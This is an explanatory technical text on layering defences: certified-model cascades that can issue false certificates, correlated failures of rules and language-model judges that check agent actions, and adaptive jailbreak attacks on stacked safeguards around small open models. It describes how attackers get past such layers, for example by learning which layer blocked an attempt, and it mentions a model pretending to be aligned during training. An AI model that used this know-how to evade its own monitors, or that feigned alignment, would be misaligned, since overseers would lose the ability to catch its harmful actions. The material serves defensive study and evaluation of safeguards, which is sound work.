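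The general proof has the same structure. It needs an input x that Model 2 certifies with label y but Model 1 cannot certify, and a second input x′, within the limit of x, that Model 1 certifies with a different label y′. Soundness allows this, because Model 1 can label both points y′ without certifying x.

Mangal and colleagues turned this proof into an attack. It searches for a small change that makes the earlier models lose their certificates while a model with a wrong label gains one. They tested it on 15 published cascades of two to seven models, and found false certificates in all of them. Five of the results are:

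| Images and limit | Best single model, certified accuracy | Cascade, claimed certified accuracy | Cascade, accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.1 | 95.5% | 96.3% | 11.2% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 56.2% | 65.4% | 7.7% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.58 | 44.0% | 74.5% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 52.7% | 64.9% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | 50.3% | 58.7% | 57.2% |

The damage was much greater on the digits than on the photographs, perhaps partly because of how the developers had trained the cascades. Each later model learned only from images that the earlier ones could not certify, so it could be poor at ordinary digits. An equal vote among the six models in the table's first cascade labelled only 61.7% of the digits correctly, compared with 99.0% for the best model alone.

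Mangal and colleagues conclude that a cascade's accuracy under attack is almost always lower than the certified accuracy of its best single model, but their results show this for only seven of the 15 cascades. In the other eight, the cascade's accuracy under attack was higher. That doesn't prove these eight cascades are better, because a stronger attack might find more failures.

Separate certificates for different parts of an input may not hold when several parts are wrong at once. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) studies AI agents that act on records returned by other software. In its example, an agent proposes to approve a payment with a risk score of 0.46. The limit is 0.60 if the score came from a credit check and 0.52 if it came from a sanctions check. The record names the credit check, but that entry could be out of date, and the true score could be up to 0.10 higher. Either error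 alone would leave the score within the limit, but both together could put it at 0.56, above the 0.52 limit for a sanctions check.

Checking each uncertainty separately can miss a failure that occurs when both errors happen together. A recorded score of 0.46 is below the sanctions check's limit of 0.52, and the highest score it could represent, 0.56, is below the credit check's limit of 0.60. Both tests therefore pass, but a score of 0.56 would exceed the sanctions limit. The same problem affects every recorded score above 0.42 and up to 0.50. Delattre and colleagues fix it by testing the full range of possible scores for each possible source, and they send the payment to a person if any combination fails.

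### Combinations that stay sound

A vote can combine certified models safely if it counts every uncertified vote as a possible vote for a rival label. Mangal and colleagues certify the winning label only if its certified votes outnumber all the uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any one rival. Suppose three of five models certify "malicious", one certifies "harmless" and one has no certificate. A small change to the input could at most move the uncertified vote to "harmless", which would still lose by three votes to two.

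Such a vote can have a higher certified accuracy than any of its members. For example, if three models are each certified and correct on 50 of 100 images, and exactly two of them succeed on each of 75 images, the vote is certified and correct on 75. In practice, voting rarely helped. When Mangal and colleagues trained three models separately on the same photographs, an equal vote had a certified accuracy of 43.5%, against 46.4% for the best model alone, because the models succeeded on mostly the same images. The cascades' models succeeded on too few of the same images, and the learned voting weights usually gave one model more than 99% of the vote.

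The proof about cascades also suggests a simple repair. The system answers only when at least one model certifies the label and all the other models give the same label, and otherwise it abstains. If a change within the limit produced a certified answer with a different label, the model that certified it would also give that label to the original input. The models would then have disagreed on the original input, and the system would have abstained. A change within the limit can therefore cause the system to abstain but never to give a different answer. In the two-model example, the scanner would hold both files. The drawback is that the system abstains whenever any model disagrees.

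Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, instead certify the choice between models. Their system, ACES, has a smoothed selector that sends each image either to a smoothed model or to a more accurate ordinary one. When the selector certifies its choice of the smoothed model, the final radius is the smaller of the selector's radius and the model's, so no change within it can alter the choice or the label. When the selector certifies neither choice, the system returns a label only if both models agree on it, without a certificate. The operator can adjust how often the selector chooses the smoothed model. On ImageNet, four settings gave these results:

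| Setting | Correct on ordinary images | Certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model only | 83.4% | 0% |
| Mostly the ordinary model | 80.0% | 28.2% |
| Mostly the smoothed model | 68.8% | 39.2% |
| Smoothed model only | 57.2% | 42.2% |

The setting with 80.0% accuracy certified the smoothed model's prediction for only 45% of the images. The certificate did not protect the others, so an operator should treat their labels like those of any undefended model.

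Another option is to smooth several models as if they were one. *CEAR* (2026) reports that, with σ = 0.5 and a radius of 1.5, one such ensemble reached a certified accuracy of 55%, compared with 39% for a single smoothed model. This takes more computation, because every noisy copy of the input has to pass through every model.

Some systems need one step to influence the next, for instance when the first finds the important part of a picture so that the second can concentrate on it. An earlier method chose the noise level separately for each input and then applied the usual smoothing formula, which was unsound because an attacker's change to the input could also change the noise level chosen.

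Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, solve this problem with a theorem from differential privacy. Each step sees the input only through fresh random noise, and the theorem limits how much all the steps together can reveal about a small change, even if each one depends on the results of those before it. For two steps with noise levels σ₁ and σ₂, the certificate is the same as for one step with noise σ, where

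1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂².

If the operator wants the certificate that comes with σ = 0.5 and the first step uses σ₁ = 1.0, then 1/σ₂² = 1/0.5² − 1/1.0² = 3, and σ₂ is about 0.58. The first step uses its noisy copy of the image to make a mask that fades out unimportant pixels. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, who can change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, masking also removes part of the attack, so the second step needs less noise. If the mask keeps a quarter of the pixels and sets the rest to zero, the noise level halves to about 0.29, and the classifier sees a clearer picture with the same guarantee. Masking doesn't reduce the noise needed against an ℓ2 attacker, who can put the whole change into the remaining pixels.

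The gains depend on the task. Accuracy rose by up to 15 percentage points on a benchmark that Lyu and colleagues built from CIFAR-10 to test adaptive methods, but certified accuracy on ImageNet rose by at most 1.6 points.

### What to do without a certificate

A system that answers only when it can certify the answer needs a plan for the inputs it refuses. Delattre and colleagues prove that any sound check must refuse some cases near the boundary between safe and unsafe, so better engineering can reduce refusals but not eliminate them. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' ImageNet test, standard smoothing left about 30% of images without a certificate, even at the small radius of 0.14.

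If the malware scanner's model abstained at the same rate and received 10,000 files a day, 3,000 would need another decision. At five minutes each, human reviewers would spend 250 hours a day on them, full-time work for more than 30 people. If a sandbox settled 95% of these files first, 150 would remain, and two people could handle them. The sandbox needs spare capacity because an attacker may force abstentions. If the model abstained on all 10,000 files, the sandbox would have more than three times its usual work, and reviewers would have about 42 hours of work a day.

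The operator also has to decide what happens to a file while it waits. Microsoft described an example from October 2017, in which someone in St Petersburg downloaded the Bad Rabbit ransomware, disguised as an update to the Flash video player. The antivirus software flagged the file as suspicious and locked it while models in Microsoft's cloud examined it. Within seconds, one of them gave it an 81.6% probability of being malware. The default threshold for blocking was 90%, so the software let the file run.

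A sandbox continued to examine the ransomware. Using evidence of the program's behaviour, another model gave it a malware score of 90.7%, and the cloud service began to block it 14 minutes after the first download. Nine people had already become victims, but the tenth person to download it was protected. Holding the file until the sandbox finished would have protected all nine, but the same rule would have delayed many legitimate programs. Microsoft lets customers choose a lower threshold or a longer wait if they accept more false alarms.

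A backup model should be more cautious than the model it replaces. If the certified model abstains and an ordinary classifier then releases the file, an attacker only has to force an abstention and fool the ordinary classifier. A simple backup with fewer permitted answers is safer, for example one that can release plain text and pictures but holds anything that can run code. If a person makes the decision, they should see the sandbox results and the sender's history as well as the model's top label, since the attacker may have manipulated that label.

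### Run-time assurance

Control systems, such as those of cars and aircraft, may be unable to wait for a reviewer. Engineers instead use run-time assurance, in which a monitor switches from a complex controller to a simpler, trusted one before the system becomes unsafe. The monitor only has to check that the trusted controller could still prevent an accident, not whether the complex controller is right.

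Suppose a neural network is driving a car at 20 metres per second, and the trusted controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. The car then needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the road every half second, the car can travel another 10 metres between checks. The monitor therefore has to switch to the trusted controller when an obstacle is 50 metres away, plus a margin for measurement errors and the brakes' response time. Switching only after the network makes an obvious mistake could be too late.

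Most of the proof this design requires concerns the monitor, the switch and the brakes, which are much easier to verify than the network. The design fails if the monitor relies on the same camera image that has fooled the network, so the monitor needs its own sensor, such as radar. The network's abstention can be one trigger for the switch, but it can't be the only one, because the network wouldn't abstain if an attacker had spoofed a certificate.

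The same idea works for the scanner once a file is running. Regardless of the label the model gave the file, a monitor can count how many documents the program changes each minute, pause the program if the count passes a set limit, and restore the documents from copies. The limit has to be low enough that the copies cover everything the program can change before the pause.

Switching too readily is also risky, because frequent emergency braking can cause accidents and an attacker could trigger it deliberately. Developers therefore have to test how often the monitor intervenes in normal use and how the system returns control afterwards.

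### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. For a certified model, it connects the proof to the facts about the real system that the proof takes for granted. Part of a safety case for the malware scanner might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Check during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature changes within 0.5 don't alter a certified label | Smoothing proof and vote counts | The software applies the proof correctly | Recalculate a sample with separate software |
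| Changes of up to 2.5 points in the encrypted share are covered | The scaling factor of 20 | Nobody has changed the scaling | Compare the settings with the approved version |
| Poisoned files have not corrupted the model | Signed list of sources and a poisoning certificate | The attacker controls few training files | Audit every new source |
| Every held file gets a decision within an hour | Load test | No more than 30% of files lack a certificate | Alert staff when the rate passes 30% |

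If a check fails, the operator knows which claim no longer has support. For instance, a change to the scaling affects the second claim but not the first.

Delattre and colleagues likewise separate the formal guarantee from its preconditions and from the remaining risk. They set the allowed drift in a score to cover 95% of the errors in their fault tests. The other 5% lie outside the guarantee and belong in the safety case as remaining risk. They also point out that a small failure probability for each decision adds up over months of use. If the scanner issues 7,000 smoothing certificates a day with a permitted failure rate of 0.1%, an average of up to seven a day could be false. The real number is probably much lower, but the safety case has to use the proven upper bound.

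Two proposals from 2026 would let software check parts of such an argument. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) attaches a list of assumptions to each certificate and calculates how much a change can grow as it passes through the whole pipeline. It also records which results a proof checker has confirmed and which exist only as specifications. *GenOS* (2026) proposes issuing a certificate when a model, prompt or tool is replaced, recording whether each safeguard is proved sound, has a known limit on wrong approvals, or has no support. Software can confirm that these records are complete and consistent, but people still have to check whether the assumptions hold in the real system.

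### Evidence before removing a layer

Operators may drop other defences once a model is certified, but this risk is easier to manage if removing a layer requires as much evidence as adding one. The operator should start with the safety case, because other layers may depend on the one under review. For instance, a company that stopped tracing its training files would lose the main evidence that its model was free of poisoned data, even though its robustness certificates would look the same.

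The operator then needs to know which attacks only this layer stops. One way to find out is to run the layer on a test copy of the system, ignore its decisions, and count the attacks that only it would have caught. Even if the count is zero, the layer may still stop some attacks that nothing else does. With a count of zero in 300 independent test attacks, the true share of attacks that only this layer would stop could be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. With zero in 30, it could be almost 10%.

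Records of past attacks are not enough to show that a layer can be safely removed, because attackers choose their methods with the existing defences in mind. A filter that blocks macros, small programs inside documents, may catch nothing for a year because attackers know it is there. Testers should therefore attack a version of the system without the layer, with full knowledge of the change. They should include attacks outside the certificate's threat model, such as making large changes to a file or using a stolen signing key.

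A layer that stops one attack in a thousand may be worth keeping if it takes few resources to run and the attack would be disastrous, but it may be worth removing if it blocks hundreds of legitimate files a day. An operator who removes a layer can limit the harm from a mistake by removing it for a small group of users first, provided that staff can restore it quickly and have agreed in advance which results would make them do so.

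## How often layers fail together

An operator deciding whether to keep a layer needs to know how many attacks would get past all the others. People often estimate this by multiplying the layers' miss rates, which assumes that each layer catches the same share of the attacks that got past earlier layers as it does of attacks in general. Under that assumption, two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%. Measurements from 2026 suggest that the assumption roughly holds for some pairs of layers and is far off for others.

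### Correcting the multiplication

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact joint miss rate for two layers that examine the same input and have miss rates p₁ and p₂:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

The first term is the simple product. In the second, ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is zero if the misses are unrelated, positive if the layers tend to miss the same attacks, and negative if they tend to miss different ones. For two layers that each miss 10%, the formula gives:

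| Correlation ρ | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| −0.11 | about 0% |
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss rate but would be hard to detect in a small test. At a correlation of 1, the second layer catches nothing that the first misses.

The possible error from assuming that layers fail independently grows with the number of layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together in one case in ten billion if the failures are independent, but in one case in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

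### Why separately built layers miss the same attacks

Two layers' failures can be correlated even if the layers share no code, data or maker, because some attacks are harder to catch than others. Suppose half of all attacks are hard, and each layer misses a hard attack with probability 0.19 and an easy one with probability 0.01, so each misses 10% overall. Suppose also that, for any given attack, one layer's result doesn't affect the other's. Both layers then miss 0.19² = 3.61% of the hard attacks and 0.01² = 0.01% of the easy ones, or 1.81% of all attacks. Multiplying their overall miss rates would give only 1%. The true rate is higher because an attack that has passed the first layer is probably a hard one, which the second layer is more likely to miss too.

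Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved the general result for computer programs written separately to the same specification. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two programs then fail together with probability

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance, a measure of how much difficulty differs between inputs. The first term is the simple product. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice separately written programs should fail together more often than multiplication predicts. In the example above, the variance is 0.0081, which is the extra 0.81%. With three such layers, the joint miss rate is 3.4 times the product, and with five it is 12 times.

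In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the versions vote on the output. The method assumes that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in a 1984 experiment, published in full in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more.

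Six of the 27 programs never failed, and all but four were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

The students made similar mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Programs from both universities shared such faults, so a common teacher does not explain them.

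Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. About forty years after the experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated it with AI systems in place of students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the entry test. Two or more of those 48 failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

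Redundancy still removed about two thirds of the failures. A single program failed on an average of 387 tests, and a majority vote of three programs failed on 131. Multiplying failure rates, which assumes that programs fail independently, would have predicted an average of well under one failed vote per million tests. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, report clear evidence of some gain from diverse software in general, but no agreement on its size.

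Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs came from the same population of programmers, so the same inputs were hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered programs developed by deliberately different methods, which can find different inputs hard. In the example with hard and easy attacks, suppose the second layer instead misses 1% of the attacks that are hard for the first layer and 19% of the others. Each layer still misses 10% overall, but together they miss only 0.19%, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. Small differences are unlikely to achieve this. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes to the programmers' working environment would do little to reduce correlated failures.

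*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI systems that write, check and attack software. Two such systems may share training data, an underlying model, a training method, or the tools and prompts around the model. Buying the second system from another company changes only some of these, since different companies often train on the same public text. Ghanem argues that a fixed rule, a conventional program analyser or a formal proof can restore independence for the faults it covers, because it uses a different method. He presents the claim that AI builders, defenders and testers fail together as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured across all three.

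Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in methods of aligning AI, which means making a system pursue the goals its developers intend. They judged seven methods against seven conditions that could make them fail, such as a model that pretends to be aligned during training. Three methods that fit easily into current practice shared almost all their weaknesses: learning from human ratings, learning from an AI's ratings, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Training models to debate in front of a human judge and adjusting a model's internal representations largely complemented each other. Dung and Mai reached these judgements by argument, without measuring failure rates, and call them exploratory.

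### Rules and language-model judges

Layers around AI agents are easier to measure. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested five layers that check an agent's proposed action, such as running a command that deletes a database, and allow or block it. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the action's text. The other four were language models acting as judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. All five checked the same 560 harmful actions.

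| Pair | Missed by each alone | Predicted by multiplying | Missed by both | Effective number of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.32 |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.06 |

The two judges each missed 59 harmful actions, and 29 of these were the same. Each judge caught about 90% of harmful actions overall but only half of those the other missed, a correlation of about 0.43 between their misses. The rules missed 7 of the 59 actions that one judge missed, or 12%, which is close to their overall miss rate.

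The last column converts the joint miss rate into a number of independent layers. Yang defines it as

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For the two judges, g is 0.105. One layer with that miss rate would let through 10.5% and two independent ones 1.1%. The measured 5.2% lies between these figures, and the formula places it at 1.32 layers.

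n can be misleading when one layer misses far more attacks than the other. Suppose one layer misses 50% of attacks and the other misses 1%, all of which the first also misses. The weaker layer adds nothing, yet n is 1.74. Yang therefore reports, beside every result, the value n would have if the layers' misses overlapped completely. For the pooled pairs of rules and a judge, this value was close to 1 in most cases, so their high scores come mainly from missing different actions.

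Adding more judges helped only slowly, and all four together were worth 1.65 layers when Yang counted a request for human review as a miss. Judges from different companies did little better than judges from the same one. When a fifth judge, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was paired with each of the others, the pairs were worth between 1.26 and 1.34 layers. Some of the overlap arises because certain actions are hard for every judge. Yang estimated that this explains 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on how he measured difficulty.

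The results also depended on whether a human reviewer was available to handle uncertain cases. OpenAI's model sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a reviewer. Its miss rate was 1.4% if a reviewer stops those actions and 9.8% if nobody is there to review them. An operator has to decide whether to count such referrals as caught or missed before comparing layers, and the same is true of abstentions by a certified model.

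The favourable result for rules has limits. Only seven actions passed both the rules and the judge in the table, so the true joint miss rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%. The formal test Yang had planned did not establish independence for any pair of layers. The rules also missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a separate collection of cloud and infrastructure commands, which they did not target. A layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what the other layers miss, even if it is independent. The misses of the rules and judges overlapped considerably more on a set of risky scripts from another research team, where every layer missed more than half.

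No attacker tried to evade the layers in any of these tests. An attacker who knows the rules can write a harmful action that matches none of them, and can word the same text to try to fool the judges.

### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against attackers who adapt. They placed the safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open language model that only weakly resists harmful requests. One was a guard classifier, a separate model that checks both the request and the answer. Two others checked for unusual text, two monitored the protected model's internal activity, and one added instructions encouraging it to refuse. The last ran the model on several randomly altered copies of the request and took a vote, much as randomized smoothing does.

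Safeguards can "fail together" in three different senses. An attacker may get the same forbidden answers past each safeguard, using a different prompt for each. A single prompt may pass both safeguards, which is the case the joint miss formula describes. Or an attacker may defeat the whole system with all its safeguards running. None of these reliably predicts another.

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran an automated attack against each safeguard separately, for 100 forbidden requests, and repeated it three times. Among pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard classifier, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. This is not strong evidence of shared weaknesses, because two runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62. The most correlated pair exceeded this by only 0.026, much less than the variation between runs, so Alotaibi and Ahmed could not distinguish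 any pair of safeguards from two runs of one attack. The difficulty of the individual requests accounted for about 71% of the correlation among the pairs without the guard.

The researchers then gave all the safeguards the same 800 attack prompts. Two safeguards had a perfect correlation of 1 because neither blocked a single prompt. Two more blocked very few. A correlation can therefore arise because two layers do nothing, which an operator can detect by running the same attacks with no defences.

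The tests of the whole system are the most useful for deciding what to deploy:

| Protection around Vicuna-7B | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard classifier only | 3% | 26% |
| The six other safeguards | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

The guard provided nearly all of the protection. The difference between 3% and 2% is too small to distinguish from chance, while adding the other six safeguards raised false refusals from 26% to 83%. On a second set of harmless requests, taken from a test of excessive caution, the full system refused 398 of 400.

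The results for the six safeguards also show how separate tests can mislead. When each safeguard was tested separately, 47% of attacks beat every one of them, so an operator might have expected 47% to succeed against the six together. The real figure was 57%. Multiplying the separate success rates would have given a much worse estimate. The attack succeeded on 74% of requests without any protection, so six safeguards that do nothing would each show a 74% success rate, but the product of those rates is 16% because the calculation counts the model's own refusals six times.

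False refusals were also more common than the separate tests implied. Tested separately, the safeguards refused 60 of the 100 harmless requests between them, but the assembled system refused 83. It refused 23 requests that no single safeguard had refused, because some safeguards change the text or the model's instructions and so affect how the others behave.

The ranking changed under a second attack, in which another language model rewrote the forbidden requests, using about a thirtieth as many attempts. This attack was weaker overall, succeeding on 22% of requests when there was no protection, but it got past the guard on 19%, compared with 3% for the first attack. The two searches were separate, so the comparison is rough, but the guard that had stopped almost all of the first attack gave little visible protection against the second.

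The seven safeguards together blocked all 300 attacks on Llama-2-7b-chat, an older model that refuses far more readily, but they also refused every harmless request. Both models are small, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models that companies deploy.

### Repeated attempts and adaptive attackers

A joint miss rate describes a fixed collection of attacks, and an attacker can keep drawing from it. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and each attempt is independent, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Applied to Yang's two pairs, this gives:

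| Attempts | Rules and one judge | Two judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 12% | 41% |
| 100 | 73% | 99.5% |

Repeated attempts are also correlated, but here correlation helps the defender. Suppose an attacker succeeds on 5% of single attempts. If attempts are independent, at least one of ten succeeds 40% of the time. But if the attack never works on 90% of targets and works half the time on the rest, at least one of ten attempts succeeds on only about 10% of targets. Alotaibi and Ahmed's two runs against the unprotected model show a weaker version of this effect. The success rate is 74% and the correlation between runs is 0.62, so at least one run succeeds on about 81% of requests, compared with 93% if the runs were independent.

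An adaptive attacker changes the attack after each failure in the direction that seems most promising, so later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones. The voting safeguard cut the success rate from 76% to 54% on prompts that the attacker had developed without it, but the rate was 65% when the attacker took the vote into account. Nasr and colleagues found much larger changes in the twelve defences they bypassed, but they attacked each one separately, so their results don't measure the success rate against several combined.

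Stacking layers can also lose its benefit if the attacker learns which layer blocked an attack. Suppose two independent layers each let through one attempt in 100, and the attacker can change what one layer reacts to without affecting the other. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked needs about 10,000 attempts on average, but one who learns which layer blocked it needs only about 200, because they can get past the layers one at a time. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite work by McKenzie and colleagues, who defeated a series of safeguards by breaking its stages one after another.

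Operators can make attacks harder by limiting how often someone can try and by giving the same refusal message after the same delay, whichever layer refused. These measures reduce how many attempts an attacker gets and how much they learn from each, but they don't lower the joint miss rate. They work only if the attacker can't rehearse on a private copy of the system, which anyone can build when all the layers are publicly available models.

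### Can any finite set of guardrails hold?

Apostol Vassilev, a researcher at the US standards institute NIST, published a proof in 2026 that any finite set of guardrails can be bypassed. Guardrails are the filters and rules that developers put around a language model. If the proof applies to a system, its operator can't make it completely safe by adding layers, even independent ones.

A simpler argument, from much older work on the limits of computing, leads to a similar conclusion for an assistant that runs code. The operator's guardrails, however many there are, together amount to one program that accepts or refuses each request. No program can correctly determine, for every possible piece of code, whether it will do something harmful, so the guardrails must refuse some harmless code or accept some harmful code. Adding another guardrail creates a new combined program with the same limitation.

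An operator can get around this argument by making the system refuse more. Guardrails that refuse everything never let an attack through, and an assistant that can only choose among 50 safe, prewritten replies can't give a harmful one. A general claim that guardrails can be bypassed can therefore hold only for systems open-ended enough to be useful. Even in such a system, the operator can block some actions completely. For example, an agent without permission to delete files can't delete them, whatever it reads, as long as the software enforcing the permission works.

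The existence of a bypass also doesn't determine how long it takes to find. An attack that works once in a trillion attempts and one that works every other time both count as bypasses, but an operator can tolerate only the first. Alotaibi and Ahmed's 300 failed attacks on the protected Llama-2 show, with 95% confidence, that this particular attack would succeed less than about 1% of the time on similar requests. They neither confirm nor contradict the proof.

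For open-ended systems, the proof rules out plans that depend on the guardrails never failing, so the operator also needs limits on what the system can do and a way to undo the damage. The proof is consistent with robustness certificates, which don't guarantee that every attack will be recognised.

### What another layer adds and what it costs

A layer adds most when it judges by a different method from the others and is good at catching the attacks they miss. Yang's data show the value of a different method. For each possible set of three judges, he counted the harmful actions that all three failed to stop. In total across the sets, the rules caught 86 of these and the remaining judge caught 22. If requests for human review count as catches, the totals are 31 and 21.

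A layer's own miss rate is a poor guide to how often it fails together with other layers. Adding a set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught none of the actions that had slipped past any three judges.

Neither Yang nor Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a certified model, but the same reasoning applies. Take the earlier example, in which a filter stops 60% of attacks and a certified model stops the 20% that lie within its limit. The number that get past both depends on which attacks the filter misses:

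| Attacks the filter misses, out of 100 | Attacks that pass both |
|---|---|
| 20 within the limit, 20 outside | 20% |
| 8 within the limit, 32 outside | 32% |
| 0 within the limit, 40 outside | 40% |

In the last row the certified model adds nothing, because the filter already catches every attack that the certificate covers. A certified model works best with a layer that detects large changes. An attacker needs large changes to spoof a certificate, although such changes can be hard to see. A second model certified for the same norm is likely to add less. When Mangal and colleagues combined separately trained certified models, the models mostly succeeded on the same images.

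A stack misses an attack only if every layer misses it, but it raises a false alarm if any layer wrongly flags a harmless input. Two layers that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless inputs will together flag 9.75% if their errors are independent, but only 5% if they flag the same inputs. Layers that catch different attacks may therefore raise more false alarms together. In one of Yang's comparisons, the rules and the DeepSeek judge each wrongly flagged 17 of 246 harmless actions. Both flagged the same six actions, so together they flagged 28, compared with about 33 if their errors had been independent.

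Suppose an agent system receives 10 harmful and 10,000 harmless actions a day, and one judge already checks them all. At the rates in Yang's tests, that judge misses about one harmful action a day. Adding a second judge would stop one more harmful action every two days and raise up to 470 more false alarms a day. Adding the rules instead would stop almost one more harmful action a day and raise up to 690 more false alarms. Yang's harmless actions included some chosen because they look suspicious, so ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer false alarms.

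The false-alarm rate needs to be measured separately, because it can change when the miss rate barely does. Yang tested one Claude model twice under different conditions, with the same version recorded both times. The model wrongly flagged 6 of 379 harmless actions the first time and 76 the second. An operator who had planned staffing around the first result would have had more than twelve times as many false alarms to review as expected.
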